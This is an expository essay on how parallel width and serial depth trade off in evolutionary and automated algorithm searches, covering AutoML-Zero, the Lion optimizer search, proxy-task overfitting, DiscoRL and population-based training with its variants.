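Teytaud and Fournier give an algorithm that achieves the linear part on the round bowl. On each axis, it places one candidate on either side of the current point and compares the two to find which half of the range contains the optimum. The search then moves to the middle of that half on every axis and halves the step. After twenty generations, it has located the optimum to within a millionth of the original range on every axis, whatever the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions, this takes 200 workers and 4,000 evaluations, which a single worker would have to run one after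 another.

Beyond that size, standard algorithms often fall short of even the logarithmic limit. *Log(lambda) Modifications for Optimal Parallelism* shows that this limit is tight up to a constant factor and that, in many cases, automatically parallelizing a search works better than just enlarging the population. It also proposes a small correction that strongly improves several well-known algorithms when λ is large. Experiments with large populations in *On the parallel speed-up of Estimation of Multivariate Normal Algorithm* also gave speedups consistent with the theory.

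The round bowl is an easy case, and larger populations may help more on other shapes. If the contours are stretched into ellipsoids, Teytaud and Fournier's limit rises to about (D²/2) × log₂ λ bits per generation. This limit would allow a linear speedup up to populations of order D², though they don't show that any algorithm achieves it.

The limit also applies only when the search uses just the ranks of the candidates' scores. If each score gives the exact squared distance to the optimum, D + 1 well-placed measurements are enough to solve for the optimum's position, and they can all run at once. Real scores are noisier and less simply related to distance, but they usually carry more information than their ranks do.

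### Competition between improvements

Biologists found a similar pattern in microbes that reproduce asexually. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2006) models a population of N individuals. Each acquires a beneficial mutation with probability U per generation, and each such mutation raises the growth rate by s. In a small population, one mutation spreads to everyone before the next gets established. The growth rate then rises by NUs² per generation, so a population twice as large adapts twice as fast.

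This rule fails in larger populations. With s = 1% and U = 10⁻⁸, a new beneficial mutation gets established about every 10,000 generations in a population of a million and takes about 900 generations to spread. In a population of a billion, one gets established every ten generations but takes about 1,600 to spread, so about 160 others get established before the first could take over. Without sex, mutations in separate lineages can't end up in the same individual, so the lineages compete and most of the mutations are lost. This is called clonal interference. Desai and Fisher find that, in this regime, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of population size.

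*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tracked mutations through three evolution experiments and found such waste on a large scale. Of the mutations it identified, 63% peaked and then became less common, and 36% had died out by the end. Among mutations that exceeded a frequency of 10%, 91% shared a genome with at least one other, as expected if lineages pick up new mutations before earlier ones have spread.

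The (1+λ) algorithm is even more wasteful, because it keeps only one child. If 50 children in a generation each correct a different bit, 49 of those corrections are lost, and the search has to find them again.

### Combining improvements

Sex reduces this waste by combining mutations from different lineages. Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller proposed this advantage in the early 1930s. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* also describes recombination as speeding up adaptation when beneficial mutations compete. Evolutionary searches can do the same by building a candidate from two or more parents. Lehre and Sudholt's floor does not apply to such searches, because it covers only candidates made from a single parent.

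On OneMax, a search over 10,000-bit strings could reach the optimum in two generations. In the first, it would test 10,000 candidates, each with a different bit flipped, and record which flips raised the score. In the second, it would apply all of those flips to the starting string. The mutation-only searches took more than a thousand generations with 3,200 candidates per generation. This method fails on LeadingOnes because only one of the 10,000 flips raises the score, and the later bits don't affect the score until that bit is right.

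Changes to learning algorithms probably include both kinds. Two changes that save time in different parts of training may work well together, while a new update rule may help only with a different learning rate. The more the search problem resembles OneMax, the more a wide search gains from merging changes, and the fewer generations it needs.

The floor doesn't apply to gradient methods either. A gradient gives the score's response to every parameter at once, much like the 10,000 separate flips but with far less computation. Gradients don't make a search fully parallel, because Zhou and colleagues' worst-case result on successive rounds of queries also applies to gradient methods. Many changes to a program also have no gradient.

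Informed proposals are the most important exception for current searches. *AutoML-Zero* copies one parent and mutates it at random, which is fairly close to what the algorithms in the theorem do. But a person or a language model can read the code and earlier results and use them to suggest a specific change, rather than choosing blindly among positions. If the first suggestion is right, the search ends after one evaluation. No theorem of this type can rule that out, so the number of extra candidates needed to replace a generation has to be measured in experiments when a language model proposes the changes.

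The branching-factor limit still applies to informed proposals if the search learns only from rankings. Knowledge helps by reducing M, the number of possibilities to distinguish. If an expert can narrow the options to 4,096, two generations of 64 candidates could be enough in principle, since 64 × 64 = 4,096. A search that starts with a billion equally plausible options would need at least five such generations.

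### When separate populations do better than linear

Islands sometimes give a speedup greater than the number of islands. Lässig and Sudholt constructed a problem in which islands need to alternate between evolving separately and exchanging candidates. Islands that exchange candidates solve it in polynomial time. A comparable single population almost certainly needs exponential time, and so do islands that never exchange candidates.

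Lässig and Sudholt report, in their review of related work, that islands can also be drastically faster when they recombine their own candidates with migrants. Neumann, Oliveto, Rudolph and Sudholt proved this for an artificial problem and for some instances of vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The islands can settle on different partial solutions and then combine them.

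Producing more offspring per generation can also do harm. Lehre and Sudholt mention that other theorists have constructed problems where this drastically increases the number of generations.

One processor could simulate μ islands by running each in turn, which would take about μ times as long as running them in parallel. If the parallel islands are more than μ times faster than a single population, the single population is a poor algorithm for that problem. A laboratory with one machine could get most of the benefit by changing its algorithm, and adding machines would then give at most a linear speedup over that better algorithm.

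## Short evaluations on small tasks

When improvements have to build on one another, a search needs many generations, and shorter evaluations fit more of them into the same time. Researchers usually shorten evaluations by using a proxy task, which is a smaller, quicker substitute for the task of interest. The candidates that score best on the proxy may not be the ones that would score best on the task of interest.

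### Evaluations shorter than a millisecond

*AutoML-Zero*, the 2020 search over whole learning algorithms, took this approach to an extreme. Its programs work on a small memory of numbered scalars, vectors and matrices. Each instruction reads from memory, applies one operation and writes the result back. Real and colleagues limited the operations to mathematics typically learned by the end of high school, which excluded derivatives, so evolution had to produce the code for computing gradients in any program that used them to learn. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of an instruction's arguments, or randomly rewrites one of the program's three parts.

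The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each task, a program had to learn to tell two of the classes apart. To reduce the computation, the researchers multiplied the 3,072 numbers that describe each image by a random matrix, which left between 8 and 256 numbers. They used 36 of the 45 pairs of classes for the search and kept the other nine for choosing among the programs that different searches produced.

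The search also saved time by reusing scores. Many mutations don't affect a program's predictions, such as one that adds an instruction that writes to memory the program never reads. Before each full test, the computer trained the new program for ten steps, ran it on ten validation examples, and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched one of the 100,000 in a cache, the search reused the old score. This made the search about four times as fast.

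The other shortcut was to reject weak candidates early. The search stopped testing a program if its accuracy fell below a hurdle, and it adjusted the hurdle as the population changed to save about three quarters of the compute. This increased throughput another fivefold. The search also cut off programs that produced invalid numbers or ran for more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

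With these measures, one processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second. The main experiments ran for five days on 10,000 processes, each with its own core and its own population of 100 programs, and the processes exchanged programs by migration. For a single core, this gives

5 days = 432,000 seconds

432,000 × 2,000 to 10,000 = 0.9 to 4.3 billion candidates

0.9 to 4.3 billion / 100 = 9 to 43 million turnovers of the population

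The number of turnovers is a reasonable measure of serial depth here. Every new program replaces the oldest one, so a program stays in the population for only 100 births. Apart from programs that migrate, a lineage that survives to the end must reproduce at least once per turnover. But some of those steps change nothing, because one child in ten is an exact copy of its parent and many mutations have no effect.

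The range of 9 to 43 million is an upper estimate, since some processes used much larger tests than others. The smallest test trained a program on 800 examples from one task. The largest went through 800 examples ten times for each of ten tasks, which takes 80,000 training steps. In a later set of runs with 16 numbers per image, each core performed 100 billion steps in roughly 12 hours, or about 2.3 million per second. At that speed, a core could complete 2,900 of the smallest tests per second, or 29 of the largest. If the two shortcuts together multiplied the rate for the largest tests by 20, the core would test about 580 candidates per second, or 2.5 million turnovers in five days. Processes that used 256 numbers per image would have been slower still.

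### Depth and width in three searches

Searches that train larger models get far less depth. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved the structure of neural networks that classify images. They introduced the rule, which *AutoML-Zero* later adopted, of discarding the oldest member of the population instead of the worst. A network that scored well by luck then can't stay for long, and its design survives only if its descendants also train well.

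Each of their searches trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, so an average evaluation took 3.8 hours. The population had 100 members, so it turned over about 200 times during a search. Because 450 networks were in training at any time, about four and a half of those turnovers happened while a typical network was being tested. Only 44 evaluations of 3.8 hours fit end to end into a week. Allowing for the time a parent can spend in the population before it reproduces, a typical lineage would be about 36 to 44 evaluations long.

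In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran searches between these two extremes. They evolved optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights, and found one they called Lion. Each search ran for about 72 hours on 100 TPU V2 chips (Google's machine learning processors) and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. A cache similar to the one in *AutoML-Zero* identified equivalent programs, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing.

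| Search | Average evaluation time | Parallel width | Duration | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 3.8 hours | 450 | 7 days | About 36–44 |
| Lion | About 15–20 minutes | 100 | 3 days | At most about 220–300 |
| *AutoML-Zero* | 0.1–0.5 milliseconds | 10,000 | 5 days | Up to 9–43 million turnovers |

The *AutoML-Zero* times are averages that include candidates that were recognised as duplicates or rejected early. The depth for Lion counts only full tests. Chen and colleagues ran five searches from the same starting point and then another round from the best program, so the longest chain could be twice that depth.

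A depth of about 40 was enough for the image classifiers because experts had already designed most of the network. Evolution chose only the connections and operations inside two kinds of building block. *AutoML-Zero* notes that, in search spaces like this, advanced methods are often only slightly better than random search.

Good candidates are much rarer among whole programs. In a simplified version of the *AutoML-Zero* search space, Real and colleagues found that only about one random program in ten million beat linear regression trained by gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search at finding such programs, and up to tens of thousands of times as efficient on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues tested over two million random programs on a low-compute proxy task, and the best was much worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer from which their evolutionary search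 started.

### What more processes bought

*AutoML-Zero* also provides a rare measurement of how much adding parallel processes helps when the time is fixed. In a smaller version of the search, Real and colleagues used 1, 10 or 100 processes, each limited to 100 billion training steps, and repeated every setting 100 times. They tested the resulting programs on unseen tasks, where logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) had an accuracy of 0.702 and a small neural network 0.729.

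| Processes | Average accuracy | Runs that beat logistic regression | Runs that beat the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 ± 0.003 | 3% ± 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.693 ± 0.003 | 23% ± 8% | 3% ± 3% |
| 100 | 0.707 ± 0.003 | 59% ± 10% | 11% ± 6% |

The first tenfold increase in processes added 0.009 to the average accuracy and the next added 0.014. Given the margins of error, the two gains could be equal, as they would be if accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of processes.

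A laboratory with 100 processes could also have used them for ten separate runs of ten processes, which would take the same time. If each run has a 23% chance of beating logistic regression, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.23)^10 ≈ 93%

The 100-process runs succeeded only 59% of the time. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the true success rate for ten-process runs were 15%, the bottom of its margin of error, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds would be 80%. The top of the margin for the 100-process runs is 69%.

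One possible reason is that the 93% was calculated as if the laboratory always recognised the winner. In practice it would have to choose among ten programs using noisy scores, and would sometimes pick the wrong one. Extra tests on unseen tasks would help, and they can run in parallel.

Migration may also be responsible. A process replaces half its population at each exchange, so descendants of an early leader can take over all 100 processes. By this measure, the 100 linked processes were equivalent to about 3.4 separate runs of ten processes, since 1 − 0.77^3.4 is about 59%. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it didn't include ten separate runs with a final choice among them.

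The comparison between one process and ten is less informative. If each single-process run has a 3% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed 26% of the time, close to the 23% measured for ten linked processes. But the true chance for one process could be anywhere from almost zero to 6%, which would put the prediction between almost zero and 46%.

Using less compute on each candidate helped about as much as running ten times as many processes. Real and colleagues compared the full search with a basic version that had no duplicate check or early rejection and trained only on CIFAR-10. In the full version, some processes used images of handwritten digits instead, to keep the programs diverse. The basic version reached 0.681 with ten processes and 0.691 with 100. The full version reached 0.684 with one process and 0.693 with ten.

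A longer set of experiments, lasting five days, added these features one at a time. The accuracies below aren't comparable with those above because the tasks and allowed operations differed.

| Version of the search | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| With migration added | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| With duplicate detection added | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
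| With handwritten digits added | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| With early rejection added | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.738 |

Going from ten processes to 1,000 raised the accuracy by only 0.003 in the simplest version, but by 0.033 in the complete version. So the features that save computation helped much more at 1,000 processes than at ten. One plausible explanation is that most populations get stuck on simple programs, and extra populations help only if each has enough evaluations for a reasonable chance of getting past them.

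With all the features, no ten-process run beat a neural network whose accuracy was 0.750. About 10% (±6 percentage points) of the 100-process runs did, as did 53% (±18 points) of the 1,000-process runs. At least one of ten separate 100-process runs would succeed about 65% of the time, which is within the margin of error for a linked 1,000-process run. So linking processes may not always carry the large penalty seen in the 12-hour runs.

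### Programs that fit the test too closely

This depth is useful only if progress on the small task carries over to the larger one. Real and colleagues evolved their programs on compressed images but wanted them to work on full ones. Before the final test, they retuned every constant in the program, since settings such as the learning rate usually need adjusting for a new task.

This was not enough for some programs, which used the length of a vector as the learning rate instead of a constant. That length happened to be a good value on the small tasks, but a vector's length generally grows with the number of its entries. If the entries have a typical size of one, the length is about 4 for 16 entries and about 55 for 3,072, so the learning rate would become about 14 times as large. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling and report that it could make performance drop dramatically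 on the larger task. Replacing the expression with a tunable constant fixed the problem, but somebody had to find the expression by reading the code.

After tuning, the best program transferred to full-size CIFAR-10 images, which it classified with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network given the same total compute for tuning. It also beat the network on three other data sets. However, each task still involved telling apart only two classes of small images, and the search space could not express some important techniques of modern networks, such as convolutions. Real and colleagues wrote that they had yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms.

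Evolution also adapts programs to the length of the test. In another experiment, Real and colleagues started from a working neural network and trained each candidate on 800 examples, going through them ten times. All 30 searches evolved a learning rate that decreases during training, which helps a network learn quickly. When candidates went through the examples 100 times, only three of 30 searches evolved one. Someone who wanted an algorithm for long training runs would therefore have got a different one by testing candidates on short runs.

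Li and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their search for reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested four winning programs, each on eight tasks other than the one it had evolved on. Three of the programs improved on the standard algorithm in six or seven of the eight tasks. The fourth did in only two, and it relied on thresholds written as fixed numbers of training steps. Li and colleagues recommend expressing such schedules as a fraction of the whole run, so that they scale with its length.

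### An optimizer from 20-minute tests

The gap between proxy and target tasks was much larger in the search that found Lion. Its proxy tasks took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the target tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large and take days on 512 newer chips. A chain of 216 tests took three days at 20 minutes per test, but would have taken about 21 months at three days per test.

Chen and colleagues tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times as large as the proxy to check whether progress on the proxy carried over. In some searches, the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task began to fall, which they call meta-overfitting. This began about 15% of the way through one search, so the remaining 85% of the generations only made the programs fit the proxy better. In another search, it began after about 90%. Across 50 searches, half began to overfit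 early, and those that overfit later tended to produce better optimizers.

Chen and colleagues chose a winner by testing programs on progressively larger tasks. Programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task ten times as large, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times as large. These tests could only select among programs the search had already found, but because they ran after the search, they added to its total time once instead of lengthening every generation.

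The winning program needed simplifying by hand. The simplified version, Lion, blends the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every weight therefore moves by the same amount at each step, apart from a term that shrinks the weights. Lion stores less information than AdamW, and in some image tasks it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the training compute. But on a language data set of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, another common optimizer. The models trained with Lion did somewhat better on a set of language tasks.

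In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested Lion and ten other optimizers, tuning each carefully, on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Optimizers that treat each weight separately, as Lion and AdamW do, performed similarly, with average speedups over AdamW of less than 1.2 times. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup reflected a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely used training recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast.

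The proxy tasks led to a useful optimizer that works on models thousands of times larger, but its advantage for language models is small. It is unclear whether the short tests are the reason, because Chen and colleagues' search space also lacked the operations needed for some advanced optimizers. Longer tests on the same space could not have found those either. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, calls for especially careful validation of machine-discovered optimizers across model sizes and training regimes.

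### Gains that shrink or grow with scale

Results for the fastest optimizers, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix, show more clearly that small tests can be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that the best of these optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. Muon was the best choice for shorter runs, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the amount of data usually recommended for the model's size.

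Stopping a long run early is not a reliable test either. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as the rate fell. A short run with its own complete schedule avoids this problem, but its results still depend on model size and data.

Other improvements become more valuable with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from a small language model. The ones they tested reduced the compute needed for a given performance by less than a factor of ten in total. An earlier estimate put the reduction from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

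Most of the rest seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with compute, above all the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for the model's loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

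A small test could easily choose the wrong innovation in such a case. Suppose change A makes training twice as efficient at every scale. Change B makes it only 1.2 times as efficient on the proxy, but its benefit grows with compute to the power 0.2. On a task that needs 10,000 times the compute, B's gain is

1.2 × 10,000^0.2 ≈ 7.6

The search would keep A, even though B is almost four times as valuable on the task of interest. Testing both at two small scales might reveal the difference in slope, if the results were precise enough. The funnel in the Lion search could have helped B only if the search had kept B until that stage.

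Historical innovations may not be typical of what a search would find, because researchers adopted them partly because they worked well in large models. Still, the finding matters for automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of it, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. The separate gains of the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes gave a factor of only 7.9. A search that tests many changes in parallel and then merges the winners should therefore gain less than the product of their individual gains.

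### Rules learned on games

In reinforcement learning, transfer from small tasks has sometimes worked surprisingly well. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a learning rule only on toy environments. The rule then achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari video games, which are far more complex.

Its successor, DiscoRL, used much larger tasks from the start. DiscoRL represents the learning rule as a neural network. Agents use the rule to learn games, and the system adjusts it with gradients instead of mutations to increase their rewards. One version learned from 57 Atari games and also worked on other sets of games. A later version, Disco103, learned from 103 more varied games and was stronger, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article on DiscoRL. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent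 Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as able to match or surpass human-designed rules on several benchmarks. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tried the same method on a small budget, replacing the human-designed games with 16 small ones whose rules came from random neural networks. Agents learned for between 100,000 and a million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million in DiscoRL. On four generated games not used in training, the trained rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm from the 2010s. On each of six human-designed games, it beat its untrained starting point but fell short of DQN.

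Training on the small games evidently gave the rule some general ability, but not enough to make it competitive. Gaspard points out that the cause could be too little training, too little variety in the games, or both. The generated games also gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, so they offered little practice at planning far ahead.

The same experiments show how a good rule can score poorly on a small test. Gaspard tested Disco103 with small agents that learned for four million steps, and it scored below DQN on four of the six human-designed games. Anyone with only these results might have discarded a rule that did very well with larger agents and longer training. Test length also mattered for the new rule. In Acrobot, where an agent must swing a jointed arm up to a target height, agents trained with the new rule almost always failed after 500,000 steps, but four out of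 five learned to succeed by four million.

### Combining short and long tests

A search can also use longer tests while it is still running. Li and colleagues compared their staged tests with searches that used only one length. All had about the same compute. These are the average scores on four tasks for SAC, one of the algorithms they evolved:

| Tests used in the search | Average score |
|---|---|
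| 50,000 steps only | 0.728 |
| 200,000 steps only | 0.691 |
| 1,000,000 steps only | 0.700 |
| All three in stages | 0.784 |

The shortest test allowed the widest search but favoured algorithms that learn quickly at first, some of which later lost their lead. The longest test measured what the researchers cared about, but each evaluation took 5.8 GPU-hours. The budget therefore covered only 13 candidates, and the search could do little more than refine a few programs.

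The comparison does not isolate the effect of staging, because the single-length searches also lacked two other parts of the method. The result also did not hold for PPO, another standard algorithm, where the search with only full-length tests beat the staged one on both tasks. Li and colleagues had set the promotion thresholds using SAC, and they claim an advantage for staging only for SAC.

Even a full-length test can mislead if the search runs it only once. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three random seeds. Spare workers can repeat the test with more seeds. A program that learns slowly at first and fails the initial short test is harder to recover, because the search never runs it for the longer period in which it could perform well.

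## Population-based training: many trials inside one training run

A short test on a small task can favour the wrong candidate, and a full-length test takes too long to repeat many times in a row. Population-based training (PBT) partly addresses both problems by testing new settings briefly on the real task, starting each trial from a partly trained model. Jaderberg and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 to adjust hyperparameters while a model trains.

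### Train, compare, copy and perturb

PBT trains a population of models at the same time, one per worker. Each member of the population has its own weights and its own settings. In a common version, every worker runs this loop:

```
weights, settings = random starting values
repeat until the run ends:
    train the weights for one interval, using the settings
    score = evaluate(weights)
    if score is in the bottom 20% of the population:
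        donor    = a random member of the top 20%
        weights  = copy of the donor's weights
        settings = copy of the donor's settings
        multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random
```

The workers share a store of scores, weights and settings. They don't need a central program to direct them, and no worker has to wait for another.

Jaderberg and colleagues also used a selection rule in which each member picks another at random and copies it only if a statistical test shows that the other's recent scores are better. This rule doesn't rank the whole population. New settings can also come from a fresh random draw instead of a small change.

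Because each change is small, raising a setting tenfold takes 13 increases in a row. The starting values therefore have to cover the plausible range. PBT then concentrates on the better part of that range and keeps adjusting the settings during training, so it produces a schedule rather than fixed values.

A toy problem from the same paper shows why copying helps. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but each worker can only follow a distorted version of this function. One worker's settings make it reduce x and ignore y, and the other's do the reverse. Working alone, each ends with one coordinate still at 0.9 and a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps, it starts from a point where one coordinate has already improved and can then improve the other, and the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain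 came from copying, and changing the settings added a little more.

### What the trials share

Population-based training saves compute because many trials share the training that came before them. In Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment, 32 workers each trained a model for 400,000 steps and could change hyperparameters every 2,000 steps.

rounds = 400,000 / 2,000 = 200

cost of trying one new setting = 2,000 steps, or 0.5% of a run

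A researcher who trained every model from scratch would need 200 full runs, one after another, to make 200 successive decisions. PBT makes up to 200 in the time of one run. It uses as much compute as 32 full runs, the same as a random search with 32 workers, plus a little for evaluating and copying.

A member that is doing well keeps training with its current settings, so not every decision produces a new trial. If the bottom 20% copied better members in each round, six of the 32 members would get new settings each time, for a total of 1,200 trials over the whole run.

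Without inheritance, testing a new learning rate at step 300,000 would first require training a model for 300,000 steps. To rebuild the starting point for each of the 200 intervals, a worker would need

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million steps

This is about 100 times the 400,000 steps that it takes with PBT.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models PBT as two processes that run at different speeds. The fast one is gradient descent, which changes the weights continuously. The slow one makes occasional jumps, replacing a member's weights and settings with altered copies of a fitter member's. Gradient descent steps must still run one after another, so PBT can't finish sooner than a single complete run, but it avoids repeating that run for every round of tuning.

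The laboratory with one-day evaluations could therefore make 96 successive decisions in a day if it made one every 15 minutes. It could make as many with 15-minute tests from scratch, but the trials inside the training run use the full-sized model.

An inherited trial answers a narrower question than a full evaluation, however. It measures what a setting does to a particular half-trained model over the next interval, and not what it would do over a whole run. The score also reflects all the training that the weights have had so far, most of it under earlier settings. A model that was lucky early on can therefore spread poor settings for a while. (Asynchronous successive halving also continues partly trained models, but it never changes their settings.)

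### Results with equal numbers of workers

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of workers training independently:

| Task | Workers | Independent | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 3D games (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, four games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, six mini-games (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
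| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

In the games, the independent workers did a random search. The translation baseline was harder to beat because its settings and learning-rate schedule had already been tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial using a statistical model of earlier ones. The gain was small, at 0.35 BLEU (a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones), but PBT needed only a single run to find a schedule much like the hand-tuned one, which had taken many runs.

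For Atari, the paper also gives results for different population sizes. Each cell shows the score for random search, then for PBT.

| Workers | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,742 / 1,511 | 3,970 / 4,110 | 5,635 / 5,509 | 1,838 / 1,958 |
| 20 | 1,645 / 2,454 | 3,884 / 4,202 | 5,280 / 5,714 | 1,881 / 2,213 |
| 40 | 1,947 / 2,752 | 4,018 / 4,481 | 6,177 / 8,124 | 2,079 / 2,228 |
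| 80 | 2,055 / 3,018 | 4,279 / 5,386 | 6,506 / 9,001 | 2,166 / 2,292 |

With ten workers, PBT was behind random search on two of the four games. With 40 workers, it beat random search with 80 on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that a population of 20 to 40 is enough for consistent gains and that larger populations bring diminishing returns. PBT's geometric mean score across the games rose by 18% from ten workers to 20, 14% from 20 to 40, and 11% from 40 to 80.

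Going from ten workers to 80 still raised PBT's scores by 50% on average, compared with 15% for random search. A search that builds on its own results evidently benefits more from width than one with a serial depth of one, although each figure is an average of only three runs.

### Why both kinds of copying matter

PBT copies weights and settings together, and its gains could come from either. Jaderberg and colleagues tested the two separately on four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 workers. The average score was 57.5 for random search, 55.3 when members copied only weights, 43.4 when they copied and changed only settings, and 68.4 with full PBT. Copying only weights still helped on two of the levels. In another test, agents trained from start to finish with the final settings of a PBT run did worse than agents whose settings could change during training.

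In reinforcement learning, an agent may find a good strategy early by luck, and PBT spreads that strategy by copying the agent's weights to other workers. This copying also reduces variety in the population. In the two populations whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues drew, all the final members descended from a single starting model.

This can happen quickly. In a population of 40 with the 20% rule, eight members copy from the top eight in each round, so each of the top eight is copied once on average. If one member's descendants keep outranking the rest, their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and then 40 in seven rounds. In practice, some of the altered copies do badly and slow this down.

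### Quick gains crowd out slow ones

PBT's central weakness is that it selects for whatever raises the score by the next decision. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate keeps the weights fluctuating, so they score poorly, but they can still move a long way. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which improves the score immediately but slows further progress.

Suppose a low rate gains three points in its first interval and 0.1 in each later one, while a high rate gains one point in every interval. The low rate is ahead for three intervals and behind from the fourth. After ten intervals, the low rate has gained 3.9 points and the high rate ten. A population that selects after every interval may have no high rates left by then.

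Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran PBT with 50 workers and a decision every 2,400 steps, and it started lowering the learning rate almost immediately. New models trained on the resulting schedules averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-designed schedule.

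The factors 0.8 and 1.2 also bias settings slightly downward. Since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, a setting that rises as often as it falls loses about a third of its value over 20 changes. The ImageNet experiment used factors that cancel out (0.5 and 2, 0.8 and 1.25), so the early decline there must have come from selection.

The harm may take a long time to appear. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained simulated robots to move, with 32 workers and a decision every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or about level with it on four of five tasks. After a billion steps it was behind on four:

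| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequency PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT's score rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 during the last 950 million steps, while random search's score more than doubled.

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Low learning rates can take over the population, after which no member explores enough to find anything better. Repeated cloning can also leave every member near the same mediocre solution, such as a humanoid that runs on one leg. To isolate the second cause, they fixed all the settings and let members copy only weights. Copying weights alone beat independent training on HalfCheetah and Walker2D but could fall behind it on other tasks.

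They also ran PBT with longer intervals. On Humanoid, the best of the four they tried was 50 million steps, which allows only 20 rounds in a billion steps instead of 1,000. Having fewer rounds mattered less than basing each decision on an informative test rather than a misleading one. On HalfCheetah, the best interval was 25 million steps.

The number of rounds in a run is the run's length divided by the interval between rounds, so shorter intervals always add depth. But if a change takes 20 million steps to improve performance, a search that selects every million steps will usually discard it. The time good changes take to improve performance therefore limits the number of useful rounds in a run.

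### Longer horizons

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, called FIRE PBT, divides the workers into several populations. The first selects for the current score, as usual. The second selects for weights that improve quickly when trained with the first population's settings. Weights that have trained at a high learning rate may score badly now but improve fast when the rate drops, so selecting for improvement keeps them from being discarded. Separate workers, called evaluators, do this trial training, and when the result beats a member of the first population, that member copies the weights.

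FIRE PBT assumes that, of two models with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, new models trained with the schedules it found using 50 workers reached 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as with the hand-designed schedule. Schedules found with 22 workers gave 76.0%.

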